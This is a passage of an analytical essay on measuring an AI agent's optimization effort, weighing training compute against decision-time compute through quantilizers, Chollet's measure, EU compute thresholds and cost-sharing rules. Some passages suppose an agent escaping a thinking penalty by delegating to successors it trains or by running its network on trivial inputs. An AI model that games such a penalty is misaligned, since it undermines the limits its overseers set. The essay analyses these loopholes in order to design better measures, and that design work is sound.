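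The result also depends on using o3-mini as the reference model, because its training reduced the amount of writing it needs. A weaker one might need 5,000 tokens for the same questions, or fail them. Tokens from different models take different amounts of compute. If one pass of GPT-5.5 took as much compute as 50 passes of o3-mini, the 1,500 tokens from o3-mini would take only as much as 30 passes of GPT-5.5.

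### Extra computation from meaningless text

Even a model that answers at once runs its network on every token of the prompt, so a longer prompt gives it more computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested whether models can use this extra computation. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately, with just a number. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when each problem was either followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 or repeated five times. Latin placeholder text worked as well as the numbers.

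The gains were larger on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Ten copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 60%. Filler was less reliable than repetition and reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these problems from 53% to 32%. Earlier studies had found no benefit from filler in models released before 2024. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 3 was the first model to show a measurable gain, while GPT-4o and several others showed none.

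Filler text contains nothing about the problem, but the network computes internal values at each filler token, and attention lets later tokens use them. The computations at different filler tokens run in parallel through the same layers, so they don't give the network a longer sequence of steps. Written reasoning does give it a longer sequence, because each token the model produces goes back in at the first layer. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. A count of operations alone doesn't distinguish filler tokens from reasoning tokens, although reasoning can do much more.

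In Greenblatt's experiment, Opus 4.5 answered about half of the problems that would take a person three to four minutes, when each problem appeared five times. This figure isn't directly comparable to the three minutes that Ward and colleagues found for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times in Greenblatt's experiment, and its estimates were for students who had qualified for AIME, who are faster than most people.

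Greenblatt also found a way to recognize memorized answers. On several well-known sets of competition problems, including past AIME problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% correctly without reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to difficulty. It had probably memorized many of those answers, since a model that has to work out its answers should do worse on harder problems. On the 907 problems, its success rate fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

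### Exchange rates for language models

Developers can reduce decision-time compute by using less compute per token or fewer tokens. As with the board-game networks, training a smaller model for longer can be worthwhile because each use takes less compute. Epoch AI notes that a language model's compute per token is proportional to its size when the text is short. Better training can also let a model reach the same accuracy with shorter reasoning or fewer attempts.

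Estimates of the exchange rate between training and decision-time compute differ widely. The table shows how much less decision-time compute a model needs to reach the same performance after ten times as much training.

| What grows tenfold | Decision-time compute falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Training compute in Hex (Jones) | 15 |
| Training compute, rule of thumb for several techniques (Epoch AI) | 10 to 100 |
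| Training compute, to score 70% on a science test (MIRI) | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning compute only (Ord) | about 3 |

MIRI's figure comes from a single comparison of two models with different amounts of training, tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that the other reached with 111,300. According to Epoch AI, this kind of trade between training compute and inference compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

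Ord's rate is the lowest because it covers only the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The rate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increased a hundredfold, but only from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement learning compute increased by the same factor.

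Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16.5 for reinforcement learning. As in Hex, dividing the training gain by the inference gain gives the exponent in the exchange rate, here about 0.55, which Ord rounds to one half. At that rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of √10, or about 3, and reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

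Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same performance. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, but Ord only assumes that its reinforcement learning compute was ten times o3's. The evidence comes almost entirely from one company's charts and ends with GPT-5, so with newer training methods, the same increase in training compute could reduce token use by a different amount.

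The rate also changes if pre-training is included in the compute count, and it then depends on how much compute reinforcement learning already uses. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This 9% increase reduced the compute needed per decision by a factor of 3. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the training total by 5.5 for the same threefold reduction.

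Ord also estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to increase to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord equates that increase with about 1,000 times as much inference, and so with 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But Jones's rate, 15 times as much inference for every tenfold increase in training, gives a factor of only 225 for inference, and so about 50,000 for reinforcement learning. The conversion from inference to reinforcement learning squares the factor, so a roughly fourfold difference in inference becomes a twentyfold difference in reinforcement learning.

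The rates also affect how developers would divide their compute between training and decisions. Under Epoch AI's allocation rule, developers would put between half and two thirds of lifetime compute into training at Epoch's own range of 10 to 100. At Ord's rate, they would put only a third into training if reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the training compute.

### Preparing before the question arrives

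A model can do some of its reasoning after training but before anyone asks a question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where the background material is available before the question, as when a coding assistant already has access to a program's files. When it would otherwise be idle, the model reads the material, draws conclusions that might be useful, and writes a new version that includes them. When a question arrives, the model answers from that version and needs less reasoning.

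To test this, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into background and question. With notes prepared from the background beforehand, models reached the same accuracy using about one fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on another, but five sets of notes generally worked better than ten. When models could use many tokens after the question arrived, they did slightly better without notes on the easier set, perhaps because irrelevant material in the notes distracted them.

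One set of notes can serve many questions. With ten questions about the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with the single-question baseline. This figure is based on a token price ten times as high at question time as in advance, because fast responses are more expensive to provide.

The price difference strongly affects how soon preparing notes becomes worthwhile. Suppose a question normally takes 1,000 tokens, prepared notes reduce that to 200, and writing the notes takes 4,000. If all tokens count equally, the notes save as many tokens as they took to write after five questions. If tokens at question time count ten times as much, the notes save the equivalent of 8,000 tokens on the first question, which is already more than the 4,000 used to write them. The second method reflects what a company pays for speed, but it would exaggerate the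 reduction in total computation.

Lin and colleagues also found that preparation helps more the easier the questions are to predict. They had another language model estimate how likely each question was, given the background, and compared five groups of questions sorted by that estimate. Training has the same limitation, since it prepares a model for the kinds of cases its designers expect. Unlike training, though, this preparation leaves the weights unchanged and stores its results as text, so its computation is part of neither the training run nor the final answer.

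## Whether a measure of effort must count training

Each of the cases splits its computing differently between preparation and decision.

| Case | Where the optimization happened | Cost of one decision | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame tables | Five months of computing in advance | One lookup per legal move | No entries for positions with more pieces |
| Code-breaking tables | Preparation for one cipher or prime | About a minute for a 512-bit prime | Useless for a different prime |
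| AlphaGo Zero | Searches during self-play, then more search in each game | One forward pass without search, thousands with it | Similar programs lose in rare positions, even with long searches |
| Hex players | Training and search, traded at a measured rate | 1 to 512 nodes | Rate measured only in ordinary play |
| Chess without search | Stockfish's searches, which labelled the data | About 30 passes | Weaker moves |
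| Sokoban player | Training, which produced a search procedure, and live planning | Three ticks | Solves new levels, but plans fade on large boards |
| Language models reasoning in text | Training and written reasoning | Often thousands of passes | Can write more on harder questions |
| Language models answering at once | Training | A few passes | Fail when a question needs many steps |

Play can be strong even when each decision takes little compute, since the endgame tables give perfect play. A measure of effort can deal with this in four main ways: leave out the work done before the decision, count it, measure results instead of work, or treat stored optimization and optimization done at decision time as different in kind.

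### Counting only decision-time compute

An agent choosing its next move can decide how long to think, but it can't undo its training. If its objective included a fixed penalty for past training, the penalty would lower the score of every option equally, so the agent's choice wouldn't change. The history of the weights doesn't affect behavior either. If one developer finds a set of weights in a single training run and another finds exactly the same weights after ten failed runs, the two agents will act identically.

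A well-known theory of rational agents also leaves out the designer's work. The statistician I. J. Good had defined a type of rationality in which an agent maximizes expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that finding the best deliberation for each decision can itself take a great deal of computation. They therefore optimized the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

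l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M. Slow programs lose utility because the world changes while they compute. The formula doesn't include the time a designer takes to find l_opt.

Their main example is a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters. It can use recognition procedures of different speeds and accuracies. If each second costs c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of

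q − c × t

where q is the expected quality of its decision and t is its running time. This has the same form as Kinniment's thinking penalty. Suppose c is 0.05 and a network takes 4 seconds to read 90% of zip codes correctly. Its value is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the designers train another network to reach the same accuracy in 1 second, the value rises to 0.85, however much computation the training took.

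The objection to counting only decision-time compute is that training can replace it. Training is over by the time the finished agent makes a decision, but the designers choose how much of it to do. At the rate measured in Hex, they could cut the compute for each decision to a twelfth by training about eight times as much.

The argument that training needn't count because it is already done is weakest when the agent can train itself or a successor. Russell and Subramanian note that the learning algorithm in their work was external to the agent, and they list agents that learn as an open problem. In their formula, an agent that trains on machine M scores lower if the training delays useful actions. If the agent rents another machine, the effect on its score depends on whether the designer counts that machine as part of M.

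A better rule would count toward the agent's effort all computation that its choices can still affect, including the training of successors. This would remove the advantage of delegating work, which is the concern raised on Arbital. It would still leave out training that finished before the agent started, so a very strong agent could get a low score.

### Dividing by resources or earlier optimization

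Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a measure of intelligence that could include earlier optimization. He was responding to a suggestion that memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth could measure an AI's intelligence. He regarded these as resources a system uses, so using more of them should lower its score. He based his measure on optimization power, which is measured in bits and is higher when fewer possible outcomes are as good as the one the system achieved. To measure intelligence, he suggested either dividing this number by the resources used or measuring how much earlier optimization it would take to get the same result with no more resources.

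The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how output depends on each input and so shows the effect of adding a little more of one while the others stay the same.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, although an 80-bit result is about a trillion times as rare as a 40-bit one. Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed. He called dividing optimization by resources "handwaving" and accepted that we might only be able to rank one mind above another when it does better with the same resources.

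He also doubted that production functions would solve the problem. They suit inputs that can replace one another, such as units of computing time, but the memories someone draws on to write an essay aren't interchangeable. Market prices could put all the inputs on one scale, but traders would still need some way to value them.

The Hex results can be read as a production function with two inputs, although neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky discussed them. Players are equally strong if they have the same value of

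s × T^1.18

where T is training compute and s is compute per decision. To save one unit per decision at equal strength, a developer has to add about T / (1.18 × s) units of training. That is about 1 million units for the agent built for 1 million decisions, and about 100 million for the one built for 100 million. There is therefore no fixed price at which to convert one kind of compute into the other.

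The ranking also depends on which measure of compute we divide strength by. The agent built for more decisions looks 12 times better per unit of decision-time compute but about 8 times worse per unit of lifetime compute.

### Controlling for knowledge and experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store a suitable action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game, then respond to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, it could master the game with almost no ability to generalize.

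Chollet's measure therefore compares what a system learns with what it was given. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages over tasks, giving more weight to those that people value. Generalization difficulty is higher when good performance requires something different from the simplest behavior that worked in training. Priors are relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

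Chollet defines these quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, but only 600 bits if the program can use the untrained system. The untrained system then supplies 400 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.4. If the training data supply another 300 bits, experience is 0.3, and the formula divides by their sum, 0.7. Data add nothing to experience if they are irrelevant or repeat what the system has already absorbed.

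The measure counts information, which can differ greatly from computation. The seven-piece chess tables take up 18.4 terabytes, but a short program can generate them from the rules of chess. Algorithmic complexity ignores running time, so for a system that already contains the rules, the five months spent computing the tables add almost no information. The same applies to AlphaGo Zero's self-play. In principle, the rules of Go and a short exhaustive-search program determine the best moves, even though no computer could finish the search.

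Chollet treats computational efficiency as a separate matter and distinguishes the compute used to produce a skill from the compute used to exercise it. He attributes intelligence to the training process, and regards a network trained to play one game as a "skill program", the output of an intelligent system. Block similarly holds that the intelligence his conversation machine shows belongs to its programmers.

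Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of it.

### Where to stop counting

If a measure of effort includes earlier work, it needs a starting point. One reader of *Optimization* said he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably make only a litter for carrying someone. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote about optimization processes and not just optimizers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as the people at the site.

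Similarly, a language model's training text contains solutions that people spent years finding, and engineers optimized the chips the model runs on. Evolution shaped the brains of both the writers and the engineers. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as nested optimization, in which a slow outer process such as natural selection trains a faster inner one.

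Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors shows how much the starting point matters. Cotra used human learning and evolution as reference points to forecast how much compute might be needed to train an AI that could transform the economy.

| What to count | Rough calculation | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain over about 30 years | 10^15 per second × 10^9 seconds | 10^24 |
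| Nervous systems throughout evolution | 10^25 per second × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

At Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, a chess player who thinks for 10 seconds uses 10^16 operations. Computation over the player's lifetime adds 100 million times as much, and evolution adds 10^25 times as much. If a measure of effort included all of evolution's computation, the difference between a quick move and a slow one would be negligible.

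Counting information instead of computation gives a different result. Chollet notes that evolution transfers information into genes very slowly, and only about features of the environment that stay stable for a long time. Evolution may therefore have used an enormous amount of computation to store relatively little knowledge.

The problem is smaller when two systems share a background. If two networks learn from the same text and run on the same chips, the work behind the text and chips can't explain a difference between the networks. A person and a machine share much less. Chollet recommends comparing intelligence only between systems with similar priors, because measuring priors fully would usually be impractical.

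### Measuring results in bits

Another option is to ignore the work and measure the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines optimization power as

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the best millionth of all possibilities scores about 20 bits. If a chess position has 30 legal moves and only one wins, playing that move scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The score is the same whether the program found the move with a lookup table, a forward pass or a long search, so stored optimization counts in full even if nobody knows how much compute the training took.

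However, the number of bits may be a poor measure of how hard the problem was. A reader named Toby gave the example of writing 10 million binary digits so that no two neighboring digits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings work (all ones and all zeros), so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce it. Writing digits that encode a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because many more strings would work, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only guess strings and learn whether they were right would find it harder than the song.

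This reply supports bits as a measure of how rare a result is, but not as a measure of effort. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same distinction. An observer can see an agent's power in its effects on the world, whereas effort depends on how its search works. Hanson also pointed out that wealth helps people achieve unlikely goals, so a high score may come from an agent's resources rather than its thinking.

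The score also depends on what counts as a typical outcome. The winning chess move scores 4.9 bits when compared with random legal moves, but only 1 bit when compared with the moves of players who find it half the time.

### Quantilizers and trained base distributions

Quantilizers make this comparison part of the decision rule. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2016 as a way to limit optimization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to its base probability. If q is 0.2, no action becomes more than 5 times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 5 times the base level, even if the utility function is badly flawed.

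The limit on optimization is log₂(1/q) bits, or about 2.3 when q is 0.2. But this measures distance from the base distribution, so it leaves out any optimization that produced that distribution. The slot machine from the discussion of thinking penalties illustrates the problem.

| Base distribution of tickets | Tickets in the top fifth | Bits relative to this base | Bits relative to the untrained base |
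|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Trained, 0.9 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The other 3.3 bits in the second row are stored optimization. A quantilizer that uses the trained base distribution still scores 2.3 bits, but its results are far more extreme.

The limit on harm has the same weakness. If 1 in a million actions in the base distribution is disastrous, the quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most 5 times in a million. If training had raised that share to 1 in 100, the limit would be 5 in 100.

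Using an untrained network as the reference would make the opposite mistake. Suppose only one token in a thousand fits at each point in a sentence. A harmless answer of 100 tokens would then score about 1,000 bits relative to random text, mostly because it is readable. A useful reference must be trained to act in ordinary, competent ways, but not to score highly on the objective that the measure is meant to limit. A model that imitates people might qualify, but further training for reward would make it a poor reference.

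### Treating stored optimization as a different kind

Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that the two types of optimization have different risks, which would make a single total for both misleading. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from its training data, and current networks generalize poorly far from that data. Millidge expects an amortized optimizer's behavior to stay near the training distribution and its abilities to improve fairly predictably, with less risk of a sudden jump.

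More compute brings an amortized optimizer's answers closer to what its data support, so adding compute could make the system safer if the data make dangerous behavior very unlikely. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The data contain no such textbook, so a model that perfectly predicts present-day text would produce what people today might write under that title.

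Readers replied that a network trained to give answers may learn to search. Millidge also raised this possibility, but thought that a fixed number of layers and no recurrence would make powerful search difficult within a single pass. One reader answered that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Later evidence of planning in the Sokoban player and look-ahead in a chess transformer supports this reply, although both systems work in narrow domains.

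Another reply was that staying near the data is safe only if the data are safe. Developers can use extra compute to generate more experience, and an agent that explores widely enough may discover the same extreme strategies as a direct search. Training can then make those strategies routine. Removing such strategies from the data before training might be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. AlphaGo Zero shows that an amortized system isn't limited to ordinary human behavior, since its training data came from its own increasingly strong play.

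Developers can also add search to an amortized model. One reader expected people to build direct optimizers on top of language models, and another described a planner that would consider a few promising steps suggested by a language model instead of every possible action. Such a planner could search much further with the same compute. Millidge also expects advanced AI to combine both types, probably relying mostly on amortized optimization.

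Some evidence supports a difference in kind between search and training. One reply compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores answers. A language model can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or reinforcement learning can train it to produce high-scoring answers directly. According to the reply, earlier research found that optimizing too hard against a flawed reward model reduces quality along a differently shaped curve for each method. Converting training into an equivalent amount of search could therefore predict the wrong failures, even if both methods reach the same score.

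Millidge's distinction is most convincing for a network that imitates safe examples, does no significant search of its own, and handles familiar cases. It is much less reassuring about a network trained for reward. We can't tell which kind a network is from its total training compute.

### Training that adds little

Counting all training compute as part of an agent's effort can also exaggerate the agent's strength. A network trained for months on random labels would use a great deal of compute and learn nothing useful. In the chess experiments without search, using ten times as much engine time for each label did not improve puzzle accuracy. KataGo's training used several times as much compute as its attacker's, but the attacker won most of their games.

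Training can also be useful without being relevant to a particular decision. If a language model has learned law, chemistry and fifty languages, dividing all its training compute among its answers would assign some of the compute spent learning chemistry to its choice of a chess move. The amount of compute behind a decision is therefore poor evidence of the decision's quality unless the training improved performance on similar decisions.

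The physical operations performed in training can include waste. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that processors often multiply or add zeros because common training methods switch off parts of the network. They would still count these operations because they want to give regulators a total that developers can't easily manipulate.

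### Training compute in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that may pose large risks. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. DeepSeek-R1 used about 650 trillion operations on each competition problem, so the threshold equals the compute for about 15 billion such answers. The threshold is about 10 times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime.

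Developers may contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the Commission considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

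Under the EU guidelines, training compute covers more than the final training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. When a developer distills a large model into a smaller one, the larger model's training compute also counts, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This rule accounts for the fact that a small model can contain the results of a much larger optimization process.

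Someone who modifies an existing model usually has fewer duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold could miss important changes. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, but it made much longer reasoning worthwhile.

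The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed some of its rules for high-risk systems. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models was still due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Casper and colleagues recommend a broad count that includes data creation, teacher models and discarded branches of development. They warn of a "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs but leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. They say the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training R1, one of its teachers.

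Their count also deliberately leaves out the compute behind free, openly available models and data, because anyone can use them and records of their origin are often unreliable. It excludes work done only to reduce risks to society too, to avoid discouraging that work. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because human-written data can be expensive but use no machine computation.

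These choices make sense for deciding which developers need oversight. But if the count were used to measure what a model can do, it would be zero for a strong open model. A training threshold also leaves out decision-time compute, so the count stays the same when a model reasons for longer.

### Different measures for different purposes

A measure of effort meant to explain why a system performs well should count training only if it contributed to the decision. Experiments can test for this contribution by removing or reducing the training and measuring how much extra search restores the same performance. A training run that used a lot of compute but improved nothing would add zero to the measure.

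A company comparing two designs that perform equally well needs to know the total cost of each, including training, failed runs and the number of decisions it expects to make. The design that uses less compute per decision may cost more overall if the company won't use it often.

A penalty on an agent's thinking should cover all computation the agent can still cause, including training runs and successors, to discourage the agent from getting around it. Separately, developers need to test what the agent can achieve and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations to find out how dangerous it already is, because neither the compute spent on each decision nor the compute spent on training measures that directly.

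In the earlier example of two agents with identical planning networks, a penalty meant to discourage delegation should apply only to the agent that trained its own network, but a test of what the agents can do should give both the same result.

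## How training compute could be divided among decisions

Training compute is spent once and shared by every decision the network later makes. Copying the weights takes almost no compute, so one training run may serve a single robot or a billion conversations. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate greenhouse gas accounting, compares a trained model to a capital good such as a factory machine, which takes a large investment at the start and then produces output for years.

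Economists and accountants have several rules for dividing shared costs, and these could also be used to divide training compute among decisions. In the formulas below, C is the training compute, N is the number of decisions the network makes in its lifetime, and s is the compute used to make one decision.

### Equal shares

The simplest rule charges each decision

s + C/N

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language models in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*. They add up the costs of training and of the experiments leading up to it, then divide by the number of inferences over the model's lifetime. They also add a share of the hardware's manufacturing cost, in proportion to how long the work occupies the hardware.

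Equal shares add up to exactly what the developer spent, which makes them useful for setting prices or reporting emissions. They are an odd measure of effort, because a decision's share can change after the decision is made. A chess program would count as having put less effort into Monday's move because it played a million more games on Tuesday. Emissions shares can change in the same way. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests a default of 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training a large model and 100 trillion tokens for its lifetime output, which comes to 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. If the developer retired the model after a tenth of that output, the share would be 1 kilogram per million, even for tokens the model had already produced. The white paper accepts this for emissions, and says that the training emissions of a model replaced early, as GPT-3.5 was by GPT-4,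 should be spread over its actual life.

Nobody knows the total number of decisions, N, when the network makes one of them, so a penalty based on equal shares would have to use a forecast. An agent could also reduce each decision's share by running its network more often. Suppose training took 1 billion units of compute and the agent has made 1,000 decisions, so each decision's share is 1 million units. The agent could cut that share to 1,000 units by running its network on another 999,000 trivial inputs. A limit on the share per decision would therefore reward useless runs.

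The result also depends on what counts as one unit of output. If we divide training compute by the number of answers, a 100-token answer and a 10,000-token answer get the same share. If we divide it by the number of tokens, the longer answer gets 100 times as much, even if most of it is padding.

### Charging the whole cost or only the marginal cost

Another rule assigns s + C to each decision, because every decision uses the trained network. This is the total computation needed for the network's first decision. It doesn't depend on N, and copying the weights doesn't change it.

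However, the charges add up to far more compute than was actually used, because a network that makes a million decisions is charged for a million training runs. The rule also hides differences between decisions, because C is usually so much larger than s. With 1 billion units of training, going from a single forward pass to a search of 1,600 passes raises the charge by only 0.00016%. DeepSeek-R1's answer to 1 + 1 would get almost the same charge as its answer to a hard competition problem.

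The marginal compute of a decision is the compute the developer would save if the network didn't make it. Once training is over, that is just s. This is the right figure for deciding whether to run the network again, but it assigns none of C to any decision. For example, it assigns about 30 forward passes per move to the chess transformer that plays without search, however much training the network had.

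The marginal charge for each decision is still s when developers plan training around the number of decisions they expect. At the rate that Jones measured in Hex, an agent that will make more decisions should have more training. At the split that uses the least total compute, however, a little more training saves as much decision-time compute as it uses, so each extra planned decision raises the lifetime total by only s. For the agent built for 1 million decisions in the earlier example, s is 850 units and the lifetime total is 1,850 units per decision. Marginal charges would therefore cover 46% of the lifetime total and leave out the other 54%, which is the training compute.

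### Shapley shares and the cost of a runway

Dividing the cost of a runway among the aircraft that use it is a similar problem. A runway has to be long enough for the largest aircraft that uses it, and smaller aircraft can land on it too. *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of this research, describes a model in which each user i needs a facility that costs c_i, and serving everyone costs as much as serving the user with the largest need.

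One way to divide the cost is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It considers every order in which the users could arrive. In each order, a user pays whatever it adds to the cost of serving those who arrived before it, and its share is the average of these payments over all the orders. It is the only division that has four properties:

- The shares cover the full cost.
- Users who always add the same amount pay the same.
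- A user who never adds to the cost pays nothing.
- When two separate costs are combined, each user's shares of them add up.

Averaging over every order would take far too long with many users, but Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found a short formula for runways. If we number the n users from the smallest need to the largest and set c_0 to zero, user i pays

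Σ (c_k − c_(k−1)) / (n − k + 1), summed from k = 1 to i

All users divide the cost of the shortest runway equally. Those who need a longer one divide the cost of the first extension, and so on, until the users with the largest aircraft pay for the last extension. Littlechild and Owen showed that this rule, which others had already proposed for landing charges, gives the Shapley value. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, listed natural properties for a division of runway costs and proved that only the Shapley value has them all.

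To apply the rule to training, let c_i be the least training the network needs to make decision i well. Suppose a network has 100 units of training and makes 111 decisions. c_i is 1 unit for each of the 100 easy decisions, 10 for each of the 10 medium ones, and 100 for the hard one.

| Part of the training | Decisions that need it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 111 | 1/111 = 0.009 |
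| Next 9 units | 11 | 9/11 = 0.818 |
| Last 90 units | 1 | 90 |

The Shapley share is about 0.009 units for an easy decision, 0.83 for a medium one and 90.8 for the hard one. Equal division would assign 0.90 to each. Shapley shares are also harder to manipulate with trivial inputs. Adding a million easy decisions lowers the hard decision's share only from 90.83 to 90.82, whereas its equal share would fall to 0.0001.

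But the training compute assigned to each decision still depends on how many decisions the network makes. If it makes a second hard decision, the last 90 units are split between the two, and each is assigned about 45.8 units in total. If a million copies of the network each make one hard decision, the share for each is close to zero. The calculation therefore requires a forecast of how many decisions of each difficulty the network will make.

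Measuring c_i is also difficult. Developers could test saved snapshots, such as those Jones kept, to find the earliest one that makes a given decision well. The runway formula holds only if every later snapshot also makes it well, but in Neumann and Gros's experiments with the game Oware, errors on openings increased again late in training.

Two decisions can each need training that the other doesn't, whereas a long runway includes every shorter one. Suppose a language model needs 60 units of general training, 5 more for a chess move and 35 more for a chemistry answer. The chess move alone would need 65 units, the chemistry answer alone 95, and both together 100. The chess move adds 65 units if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted second, so its Shapley share is the average, 35. The chemistry answer's share is the other 65. The chess move is thus assigned half of the general training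 and none of the chemistry training, which seems fair. But this calculation requires knowing how much compute every possible group of decisions would need. With 111 decisions there are 2^111 groups, or about 2.6 × 10^33, and the figure for each group depends on a training run nobody has carried out. Sampling some of the orders would reduce the number of runs, but there would still be too many to be practical for a large model.

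### Tracing a decision to its training examples

We could ask which parts of the training affected a decision, rather than how much training it needed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a method for this, influence functions, from statistics into modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training.

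Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the chosen move, and let L(z) be the loss on training example z. If there are n examples, removing z changes f by about

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so removing z leaves an imbalance. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the imbalance into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying by ∇f then gives the change in the output.

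For example, suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of 100 numbers by minimizing squared error. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 9. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the weight by (5 − 9)/100, or −0.04. The exact change is −0.0404.

Influence would still have to be converted into compute. One possible rule would divide the compute spent on each training example, including the compute used to make its label, among decisions in proportion to the size of the example's influence on each. Most of the compute assigned to a chess move would then come from training on chess games. The shares would add up to C, but each would again depend on every other decision the network makes.

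The formula can also underestimate the influence of the examples the network learned most from. Once the network fits an example perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that example is zero, so its estimated influence is also zero. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a position would get no credit once the network had learned to predict its search results exactly, even if training on that position had greatly changed the weights earlier in the run.

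Researchers also have to approximate H for large networks, because it has a row and a column for every weight. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that for neural networks the estimates often differ from the results of retraining without an example. The estimates more closely match how the finished network would change if the example counted for more or less but the network stayed close to its current weights and predictions.

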